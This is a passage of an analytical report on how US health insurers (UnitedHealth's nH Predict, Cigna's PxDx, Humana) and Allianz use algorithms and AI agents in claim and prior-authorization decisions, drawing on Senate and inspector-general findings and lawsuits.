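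The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes the case of a patient who entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019. A naviHealth document appears to project 16.6 days of care, and according to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. One such match between forecast and denial proves little, because an accurate forecast would often fall close to the day a careful reviewer would end coverage anyway. Looking at many patients who recovered more slowly than the tool expected would reveal more. The case may not involve UnitedHealthcare, which says naviHealth began working for its plans on July 1, 2019.

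UnitedHealth also says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then. The notes to a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth are consistent with this. They describe a coordinator running the tool while the patient is still in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. Both accounts could be accurate, because a coordinator could consult the forecast when choosing between a nursing facility and home care while a physician issued any denial, but that would be a larger role for the tool than helping a family plan for discharge.

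### Tests of an automated approval model

The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff published their report in October 2024 after reviewing more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. The report's most direct evidence about automation concerns another UnitedHealthcare tool, the "auto authorization model."

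In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee that oversees prior authorization heard a presentation on this model, which approved some requests automatically and sent others to staff for review. It sorted them by weighing how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money that automatic approval would save in reviewers' time. According to the minutes of the committee's April meeting, initial testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate." In May the committee tentatively approved the model. Members planned to check later whether some requests should go to staff instead of being decided automatically, and they worried about the cost of more manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division.

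According to the minutes, the company also said the extra denials occurred because reviewers had found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If so, the new denials were correct under the company's criteria. The explanation is plausible, since people overlook things in long medical records. But it came from inside the company, and the staff report includes neither the size of the increase nor an independent check of the new denials.

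A higher denial rate alone would not prove that more patients lost coverage, because the rate among reviewed requests also rises when software removes the easy ones, as in the invented example. Here the mention of missed evidence suggests a real increase, because the reviewers seem to have reached different answers from the original review on the same requests. That supports the concern that routing can make reviewers stricter. Clinicians using the technology denied more requests, and the staff acknowledge in a footnote that the minutes do not indicate that the model took over denial decisions from them.

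UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Its denials of post-acute care rose much more, but the staff do not document that the model the committee approved caused that increase.

In April 2021, the committee approved a second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's file. The minutes describe it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case," and in internal tests it saved six to ten minutes per request. When members asked about bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse must verify the evidence. That check would catch a passage the software misread but, as with an AI summary, not one it left out.

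CVS's documents are more explicit about money. The company built a model to "Maximize Approvals" of inpatient admissions, but in testing the model approved too many cases that CVS thought should be denied, which threatened profits. These "mistake" approvals were ten times as common for post-acute care as for hospital admissions. In March 2022 CVS gave low priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward." CVS told investigators that the people who issued its denials could see the tools' recommendations but were not instructed to read them or base decisions on them. An insurer can therefore follow an approve-only rule and still decide, partly on financial grounds, how many requests the software may approve.

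### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care rose steeply between 2019 and 2022. The figures below, which the subcommittee obtained from the company, are initial denials of prior authorization requests in its Medicare Advantage plans.

| Type of care requested | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
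| Nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all post-acute facilities was 10.9% in 2020 and 16.3% in 2021. The staff put the total increase since 2019 at 172%, but the rates they published give 161%. Insurers had to publish only their overall denial rate, which hid the change because post-acute requests are a small share of the total. The nursing-facility figure is the most striking because UnitedHealthcare went from approving almost all of these requests to refusing about one in eight.

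It isn't clear how much of the increase came after naviHealth took over, because the sources give different dates for the takeover. The staff call 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests, and they cite a March 2021 committee agenda that announced the move. But UnitedHealth Group told the court that naviHealth began "certain" post-acute work for its plans in July 2019. Both dates could be right if naviHealth first reviewed stays already in progress and took over admissions later. If naviHealth took over in 2021, the denial rate had already risen by about two percentage points and rose by almost twelve afterward. If it took over in 2019, nearly the whole increase came afterward, but most of it took more than a year to appear, which would be odd if naviHealth was the main cause.

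The pandemic could also have affected the figures. From March 2020 to May 2023, the government relaxed some conditions for admission to post-acute facilities so that hospitals could free up beds. This should have reduced denials, although it may also have encouraged weaker requests. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same years, which makes an industry-wide cause less likely. Something particular to UnitedHealthcare probably changed, and naviHealth is an obvious candidate. But a new contractor brings new staff, forms, training and targets as well as an algorithm, and the denial rates don't show how much each contributed.

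UnitedHealthcare also processed more than four times as many requests for home health services in naviHealth's first full year as in the year before, far more than its growth in membership could explain. Former employees told the news outlet STAT that naviHealth's technology had helped move patients from facilities to their homes. The savings can be large, since in traditional Medicare thirty days of home visits cost about $1,907 on average in 2022, compared with $14,650 for a stay in a nursing facility.

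UnitedHealthcare gave the subcommittee other reasons for the growth in requests. It had started to require prior authorization for some home services, and Medicare had changed its unit of payment for home care from 60 days to 30. The company also said that patients had come to prefer care at home, partly because of the pandemic. The first two reasons could raise the number of requests without any change in the care patients received. The staff had no data on how many home care patients had first been refused a nursing facility, which would settle the question.

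The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found the denial rates troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion, which is a fair reading of its evidence. The rates are a good reason to investigate UnitedHealthcare's decisions on post-acute care, but they don't establish that an algorithm made or caused those decisions.

### Pressure on staff and a plan to predict appeals

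The best-known evidence of pressure comes from STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, STAT described internal documents in which managers set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had forecast. For a patient with a 16.6-day forecast, 1% is about four hours, so the goal presumably applied to an average over many patients. Even an average would leave little room for judgment, because a coordinator who allowed one patient three extra days would have to cut three days from other patients' stays or miss the target.

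A 1% target is hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's description of the tool as only "a guide," since managers who wanted staff to treat a forecast as one piece of information would have no reason to measure how closely they matched it. The Senate staff mention STAT's reporting on performance goals but present no documents of their own about them. The people suing Humana allege that employees risked discipline or dismissal if they deviated from the forecast. No court has ruled on that allegation.

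In April 2022 instructions that the subcommittee obtained, naviHealth told staff who took requests by telephone, partly in capital letters, not to "guide providers or give providers answers to the questions" on the form. The company may have wanted to stop callers from learning which answers would win approval. But the instruction could also keep staff from explaining a question that a hospital had misunderstood, and the hospital's wrong answer might then lead to a denial.

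In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning at naviHealth. An email about a January follow-up meeting referred to "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. The group considered training a model on past appeals to flag similar requests early. One director said the aim was to make the correct decision at the start and so avoid an appeal. Senate staff suspected that the company wanted correct decisions mainly for patients who were likely to appeal.

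A more innocent explanation is that appeals are one of the few records an insurer has of its own mistakes, so they are a natural place to look for patterns. But a model trained on them would have little information about mistaken denials that patients accepted. If patients appeal more often when relatives can help, for example, the model could protect them better than patients who live alone. The emails describe an idea under discussion and do not establish that the company built the model.

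### The inspector general's count of nursing-facility denials

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services later studied a larger group of insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, examined requests for nursing facility admission at 19 companies in June 2024. Together the companies denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their physicians appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

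naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused medically necessary care, and questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

naviHealth's reversal rate was high, but so was everyone else's. It issued somewhat more than half of all the denials, so if patients appealed about equally often everywhere, insurers must have reversed roughly 92% of the other appealed denials. Denial rates also varied much more between insurers, from 0.4% to 23%, than between naviHealth and its competitors. The problem with first decisions on nursing care therefore seems to extend well beyond one contractor.

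Differences between patients may account for part of naviHealth's higher denial rate. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. These rates imply that residents made about 3% of all requests. Even if naviHealth had received all of the residents' requests and denied each group at the average rate for that group, its overall denial rate would have been about 13%. Other differences, such as how sick the patients were, could still have affected its rate.

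The study counted decisions by contractor and did not record what software, if any, the reviewers had used, so it did not test nH Predict. If UnitedHealth is right that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, the tool played no part in the decisions that naviHealth made thirteen months later. The study also covered only admissions, while the company says coordinators now use the tool during the stay, when they plan discharges and schedule reviews.

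The figures for inpatient rehabilitation, which is more intensive than nursing-facility care, also fit poorly with the theory that the algorithm drives denials. UnitedHealthcare's 66% denial rate, which the senators cited in their July letter, was for this kind of care, but the company told the court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation. If so, one of the company's highest known denial rates is for care in which the tool has no role, and reviewers applying strict criteria can evidently deny a great deal of care without a forecast.

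### What the reversals prove

Like the appeal figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, the 95% reversal rate covers only denials that patients appealed, so it does not show what share of all denials were wrong. Of every 1,000 denials in the inspectors' study, patients appealed about 180, and insurers reversed 171 of those and upheld nine. The other 820 patients never appealed, and the study does not establish how many of them should have received the care. The table shows how the share of wrong denials changes with that number, assuming every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right.

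| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 17% |
| One in ten | 253 | 25% |
| Half | 581 | 58% |
| All | 991 | 99% |

The true rate is probably well within these limits. Appealed cases tend to be stronger than the rest, but some patients with good cases give up because they are ill, do not know they can appeal, or would rather accept cheaper care than wait in a hospital bed.

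Even the 17% is not a firm minimum. An insurer can reverse a reasonable denial because the hospital has sent a missing document or the patient has become sicker. It might also decide that defending the denial would cost more than paying for the care. Similarly, the plaintiffs in the Humana case allege that Humana pays when a patient reaches an administrative law judge, so that no case gets as far as a review of the algorithm. An insurer that did this would have a high reversal rate partly because it wanted to avoid scrutiny.

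HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that the same 19 companies reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients who remain critically ill for a long time. By contrast, they reversed almost all appealed denials of nursing care. One explanation is that first reviews of nursing-facility requests are especially poor or start from incomplete records. Another is that insurers put more effort into defending denials of long-term acute care because it is the most expensive type of post-acute care. Both could be partly true.

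An independent review of a random sample of denials would be a better test than appeal statistics, because it can find mistakes in denials that nobody appealed. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the inspector general did such a review of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13% of the denied prior authorizations met Medicare's coverage rules. Transfers to post-acute facilities were among the requests most likely to have been wrongly denied. The 13% covers all kinds of care and is several years old, so it cannot be applied to naviHealth's decisions in 2024.

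Researchers would need a further comparison to isolate the effect of nH Predict. They could give similar cases to two groups of coordinators, show the forecast to only one group, and compare review dates, referrals to medical directors and final decisions. naviHealth could run this test easily. It could also compare admissions before and after May 2023, when it says coordinators stopped using the tool for them, although other changes around that date might also affect the result.

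UnitedHealth mainly replies that only physicians issue denials based on medical necessity, and the Senate documents and the inspectors' figures don't contradict that. But neither this reply nor the general defense of AI by the trade group AHIP explains why insurers so often reverse denials of nursing care when patients appeal. Even if physicians made all these denials without help from an algorithm, the reversals would raise the same doubts about the physicians' first reviews.

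The inspector general asked the Medicare agency to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one, and to find out what is going wrong in the first reviews of nursing-facility requests. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. In 2024, the Senate staff had similarly asked for data by type of care and called for rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing reviewers.

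### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The case is named after Gene Lokken, who entered a hospital with a fractured leg and ankle in May 2022. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was receiving physical therapy in early July, that an appeal followed its denial of coverage, and that it did not cover his later care. It denies the central allegation that it used nH Predict in place of physicians.

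In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts, because the court can decide them from the company's own documents without ruling on whether any patient needed more care. UnitedHealth promised in its description of coverage that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the court must determine whether it kept that promise. The suit is therefore unusually close to a direct test of the approve-only rule. The court may also have to decide how much a physician can rely on software before the decision stops being the physician's own.

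UnitedHealth tried to limit the evidence it had to disclose. It proposed to start with the care of the named patients alone, and later objected to producing anything from before July 2019. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected both positions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, requires the company to produce:

- its policies for post-acute claims in nursing facilities since January 2017, and its documents analyzing nH Predict;
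- documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions;
- records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors;
- the savings on post-acute claims that UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth;
- the AI review board's documents on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members.

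The records on evaluation and discipline could confirm or refute STAT's account of the 1% target. The review board's documents could show outsiders in detail, for the first time, how UnitedHealth applied its internal controls to a disputed tool, though the parties have asked the court to keep some filings sealed.

The court also refused to make UnitedHealth hand over the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. UnitedHealth does not have to produce its policies for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals either, because the plaintiffs offered no evidence to counter its statement that it does not use nH Predict there. The court cited the Senate report's finding that post-acute denials more than doubled to explain why older documents were relevant. It was ruling on disclosure, and expressly left for later the question of whether nH Predict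 makes coverage decisions.

The two sides also dispute damages. The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because they paid for decisions by clinicians and did not get them (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had waited too long to raise it. On September 1 the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to use the defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). When UnitedHealth filed its new answer on September 4, the court had not yet decided whether the named plaintiffs could represent other members in a class action.

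The Humana case, named after JoAnne Barrows, began in Kentucky in December 2023 and has followed a similar course. The plaintiffs conceded that federal law overrides three of their eight claims. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. It held that the plaintiffs could prove their contract and good-faith claims without showing that Humana owed them any benefits. Under the plaintiffs' theory, customers paid for an individual assessment but received one by AI, so even a customer who never filed a claim could have lost money. In September 2025 the two sides filed a joint status report, the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which is a step toward exchanging evidence.

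There is less evidence about Humana's use of algorithms. The company has contracted with naviHealth since 2017, but the Senate staff could not determine how much it used automation or predictive technology to deny requests. An insurer can also raise its denial rate by training people. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which the company stressed the cost of that care and taught reviewers how to explain denials.

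The plaintiffs in these disputes claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The Humana complaint, as the court summarizes it, alleges that "over 90 percent of patient claim denials are reversed" through internal appeals or before administrative law judges. This can only refer to denials that patients appealed, since most patients never appeal. The inspectors' later finding of 95% makes a reversal rate above 90% believable, at least for nursing-facility admissions. But that rate covers only appealed decisions, which people formally made.

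An error rate for the algorithm would measure how far its forecasts differed from the days of care patients needed. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce nH Predict outcome reports in the Minnesota case, which may allow experts to compare some forecasts with the dates coverage ended. That comparison would show how closely naviHealth followed the tool. Experts would also have to examine what happened to the patients afterward to determine whether the forecasts were right.

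## Cigna's PxDx: physicians who signed denials in batches

Physicians at Cigna, another of the largest American health insurers, signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 using a tool called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." The tool is much simpler than nH Predict, because it only compares the codes on a bill with a list. Cigna and the patients suing it agree that software picked out the claims and physicians signed the denials, but they disagree about whether the physicians reviewed anything.

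ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, made the practice public in March 2023 with *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article, reported with the news outlet The Capitol Forum, drew on internal Cigna records and interviews with former executives and doctors.

### How the matching works

PxDx applies to claims, so the patient has already had the test or treatment. Suppose the hip patient's physician later orders a vitamin D test to look for a cause of weak bones. The bill carries one code for the test and another for the diagnosis that prompted it. Cigna's software checks whether the diagnosis is one of the more than 200 it accepts for a vitamin D test. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software sends the claim to a medical director, who can sign many denials at once, and the patient gets a letter saying that the test was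 not medically necessary. Formally, this is an approve-only rule, because the software can approve a claim but a physician has to sign a denial.

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who became Cigna's chief medical officer, developed the system with his team after Cigna recruited him in 2010 to find savings. In a conventional review, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director examines it. This can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna saved money by paying for cheap tests without a review. Muney said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, which did not directly tell ProPublica whether it uses one.

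A 2014 company presentation shows how PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny claims too small to justify a conventional physician review. Before adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx, Cigna covered it for every patient without looking at the file. The company estimated that adding the test would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Even at $200 each, conventional reviews of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the savings, so the plan made financial sense only if the physician's part cost almost nothing.

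### 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

According to records ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours, which one physician could work in two and a half weeks. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 physicians working full time for the two months. Muney was clearly right when he told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

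The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," or a fifth of a second each. If the directors had signed all 300,000 at that speed, they would have needed about 17 hours, leaving 83 hours, enough for five-minute reviews of 1,000 claims, or one in 300. The average therefore can't prove that nobody opened a particular patient's file, but it rules out a careful look at more than a tiny share of the claims. It also doesn't show whether the denials were correct, since a physician may need only a second to correctly refuse a cosmetic chemical peel.

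Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides of the California lawsuit summarize their positions. Denial counts for individual physicians, which don't depend on that figure, also suggest very short reviews. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that physician had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the average would have been under ten seconds per claim. Two others signed more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 denials in the same period. These totals come from a monthly scorecard that shows Cigna's medical directors how fast they have cleared PxDx cases. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

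The spreadsheet lists the number of PxDx cases each director handled, and former Cigna doctors said these figures were total denials. If both descriptions are accurate, the directors rejected practically everything the software sent them. They probably had no basis for disagreeing with the list, though the list may also have been excellent. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked information as basic as the patient's race and gender. A physician who sees only that a diagnosis is missing from the list can check whether the software read the list correctly, but not whether the patient had an unusual reason for the test. Even five minutes with the same information would have added little, because a medical judgment required the patient's record or a conversation with the doctor who ordered the test.

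### Cigna's defense and the evidence for it

Cigna responded to the article on a web page, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, which describes PxDx as simple sorting software that speeds up payments and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. The company says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost services, after patients have received them. It says it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Physicians can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra, that Medicare uses a similar process, and that the savings go to its clients and customers.

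PxDx follows a fixed rule, so Cigna is right that it is not AI in the usual sense. In its formal answer to the California suit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. That denial is harder to understand, because an algorithm is any set of steps a computer follows. Whether or not PxDx is an algorithm, Cigna could use it every day without breaking its later assurance to Healthcare Brew that it does not use AI to deny claims.

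The claim about faster payment is plausible for any service that Cigna's staff used to check by hand, but it doesn't hold for the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying for all of those tests without review. "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't," said Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps private doctors in disputes with insurers. He isn't neutral, but the 2014 presentation supports his account.

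The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's count. If the other 6% were all denials, 300,000 denials would imply about five million PxDx claims in two months. Those denials would be less than 1% of all claims if Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in the same period, which is believable for a company whose plans cover 18 million people. But a high approval rate is not evidence that anyone examined the remaining claims carefully. At the pace of those two months, Cigna would have issued 1.8 million of these denials in a year.

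Because PxDx applies after treatment, its mistakes are less serious than a wrongful refusal of nursing care. The patient may lose a few hundred dollars, though the bill might discourage them from getting the next test. Cigna says doctors in its network should not charge patients for a claim denied this way, but the 2014 presentation acknowledged a "potential for increased out of pocket costs." The services appear to be mostly inexpensive, as Cigna says, though one plaintiff alleges that the company used PxDx to deny a spinal injection in 2016. Cigna denies sending the letter that the allegation is based on.

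ProPublica and Cigna describe Medicare's process differently. According to ProPublica, Medicare's system automatically stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna says Medicare rejects a claim if the diagnosis is not appropriate under Medicare's coverage guidelines, and that PxDx is better for physicians because medical directors review the mismatches. If that review is the difference between PxDx and automatic rejection, spending only 1.2 seconds on it seriously weakens Cigna's defense.

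Cigna's statement that it "does not profit by denying claims" is too broad. An employer that funds its own health plan keeps the savings, but when Cigna is the insurer, it pays the claims itself. Muney said PxDx had improved the company's finances and had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars." That may be an exaggeration. If all 50 services saved as much as the nerve test, the total would be about $120 million a year, and reaching $2 billion would take more than sixteen years.

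#### The right to appeal

In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals and leave 285,000 unchallenged. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna knew few people would spend months arguing over a small bill.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, did appeal. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test in 2021, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna physician upheld the denial because the records did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and decided, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

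His case also shows a weakness in matching tests to diagnoses. Doctors often order a test because they don't yet know the diagnosis. If the result is positive, the doctor can resubmit the claim with the new diagnosis, and Cigna says the software will then pay it. A patient with the same symptoms and a normal result has no new diagnosis to submit, so payment could depend on what the test found rather than on whether there was a good reason to order it. The problem is smaller if the list of accepted diagnoses includes the symptoms that justify testing, but van Terheyden's bone pain was evidently not enough to get his claim approved.

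### The lawsuit over what counts as a physician's decision

A former Cigna official who helped conceive the program said some executives questioned whether such fast denials were legal. "We thought it might fall into a legal gray zone," the official said, adding that Cigna's lawyers approved the idea. After the article appeared, the House Energy and Commerce Committee began investigating Cigna. HealthLeaders also credits the article with prompting the Senate subcommittee's inquiry into Medicare Advantage, which produced the documents on UnitedHealthcare.

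Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their case, named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, rests on a promise in Cigna's policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. They say Cigna broke that promise by letting PxDx decide. Cigna replied that physicians used PxDx, so a medical director had made every decision.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna was in effect reading its promise to mean that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," and the court found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. The court reached this conclusion even though it assumed that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plan's terms, a standard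 that favors the insurer.

The plaintiffs also relied on a California statute that allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court held that they had adequately alleged a violation, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm." Federal employee-benefits law overrides many state-law claims, but the court let this one continue. It reasoned that the statute changes what insurers can sell, since Californians can no longer accept decisions by software in exchange for a lower premium.

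At this stage the court had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it has not found that the software made the decisions or that the 1.2-second figure is correct. It also did not set a minimum review time or hold that a physician must open the patient's file.

Cigna now says that its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approved a denial. If Cigna can prove this, it will have a better argument than the one the court rejected. Physicians can put their medical judgment into the coverage policy in advance, and a claim for a chemical peel may need no further judgment. Applying the policy uniformly also stops one reviewer from being stricter than another.

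But a policy can't account for patients nobody foresaw when it was written, and those patients are the main reason to promise a physician's decision. A signature should count as a review only if the physician had enough time and information to reach a different answer. Cigna's own description of what the directors saw does not mention the medical record. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) cited an account of PxDx by Muney, who told ProPublica that these claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that." Unless the evidence shows that directors regularly looked further or sometimes overruled the software, the plaintiffs have the better case on this point.

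Cigna tells patients in its PxDx denial letters that a test was not medically necessary, which is the kind of decision its policies reserve for a medical director. It would be more candid for Cigna to stop promising physician review and describe these denials as administrative, like the rejection of an incomplete form, but that description would conflict with the reason given in the letters.

#### What the plaintiffs lost and where the case stands

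Cigna won on several other points. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. One of the three was Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, so her claims never went through PxDx. When the suit began, Cigna said it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the first plaintiffs, according to Medical Economics (2023).

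The court also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to coverage. Cigna later described this as a finding that nothing in the plans "prohibits the use of a system like PxDx." That overstates the ruling, since the same order held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of the plans' terms. But the plaintiffs may win without showing that Cigna should have paid for any test. The court confirmed that they can seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, which would help future patients more than those who have already paid.

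Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026, to request class-action status. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut, listed in Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). Cigna asked the court to dismiss that suit in 2024.

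The class action may depend on how the court defines the injury. Cigna argues that every service has its own coverage policy, that some patients never appealed, and that many never received a bill. These differences matter a lot in deciding who should get money back, but much less if the injury is that Cigna promised everyone a physician's decision and used the same batch process for all of them.

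### Cigna's statements on AI and the dispute with Tenet

Cigna has said little about AI and denials since the ruling beyond its one-line assurance in October 2025. It did not respond when reporters asked about its AI strategy toward hospitals for The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* (2026). In the 2025 scheduling report, Cigna describes PxDx mostly in the past tense but does not say that it has stopped using the process or that it now gives directors more time or information.

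Cigna's most prominent recent dispute with a hospital company was over payment rates. Tenet Healthcare, which runs 64 hospitals, threatened to leave Cigna's network on January 1, 2026. The dispute affected 413,000 members in Arizona alone, according to Becker's *Arizona Cigna enrollees may lose access to Tenet sites amid dispute*. Cigna told members that Tenet was demanding increases far above inflation. The companies had reached an agreement by December 31, and Becker's report of the settlement mentions no terms on AI or denials.

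Tenet's later comments don't suggest a surge in denials either. Becker's *Payer denials remain elevated, but aren't accelerating* reports that Tenet's chief executive, Saum Sutaria, told investors the company had seen no meaningful change in the first quarter of 2026 from the year before. He was speaking of insurers in general, and he partly credited Tenet's billing subsidiary, which is unusually well equipped to contest denials.

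Another Cigna practice from the same period more closely resembles PxDx. Health Care Uncovered's *Battle Between Health Care Giants Puts Patient Access in Jeopardy*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that Cigna had resumed automatically downcoding some physicians' bills, which means paying for a cheaper version of the service than the one billed. Cigna had agreed to stop downcoding 21 years earlier, in settling a large class action. Its assurance about AI refers only to denials, so it may not cover downcoding.

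## Claims agents at Allianz, Swiss Re and Lemonade: what they may decide

Insurers outside health care have also started using AI agents for parts of claims handling, and some explain the split between agents and employees in more detail than the health insurers do. Allianz, a German company with customers in almost 70 countries, has published the most. Its limits on AI vary by product. In Australia an employee decides every small claim for spoiled food, while in Germany the software pays many pet insurance claims with no employee involved.

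### Seven agents for spoiled food

In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo, a system of seven agents to handle claims under A$500 for food spoiled when storms cut the power in Australia. These claims are simple, but many arrive at once, and they used to take four days or more because staff were busy with more serious damage. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who claims A$250 after a 20-hour power cut.

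A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks that Laura's policy includes food spoiled in severe weather, and a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim. A fraud agent looks for warning signs, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee, who decides on the payment. The claim reaches that employee less than five minutes after Laura files it.

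Nemo therefore only makes recommendations. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, says that "payout decisions are never automated." Allianz's later account, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, whom the company trains to question the AI's recommendations. The two descriptions are consistent if any claims employee can approve a payment but only experienced ones handle likely refusals.

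Allianz says Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%, which would turn four days into about 19 hours. The later account reports a larger cut, from around seven days to less than one. In both accounts, the customer gets most of the benefit of automation even though a person still decides. Claims used to be delayed mainly by waiting in a queue, and the agents remove much of that wait by preparing the file before an employee opens it.

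A large storm would test this arrangement. If 2,000 claims arrived in a day and an employee spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take 67 hours, or a day's work for about eight people. If Allianz had only two reviewers, they would have to spend about 30 seconds on each claim or let the queue grow. Allianz has not published how long its reviewers take.

The reviewer also depends on a summary that another agent wrote. Suppose Laura's power failed because a tree fell on a line two suburbs away, and the weather agent found no storm at her address. The summary would show no weather event matching the claim. An employee who knew the area might call Laura, but one who relied on the summary would probably deny the claim.

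Managers use dashboards that compare the AI's output with the outcome of each claim, which is a sensible way to notice when an agent starts to go wrong. But because an employee decides the outcome, the dashboards mostly measure how often employees disagree with the agents. Almost complete agreement could mean that the agents are excellent or that employees accept whatever the agents propose.

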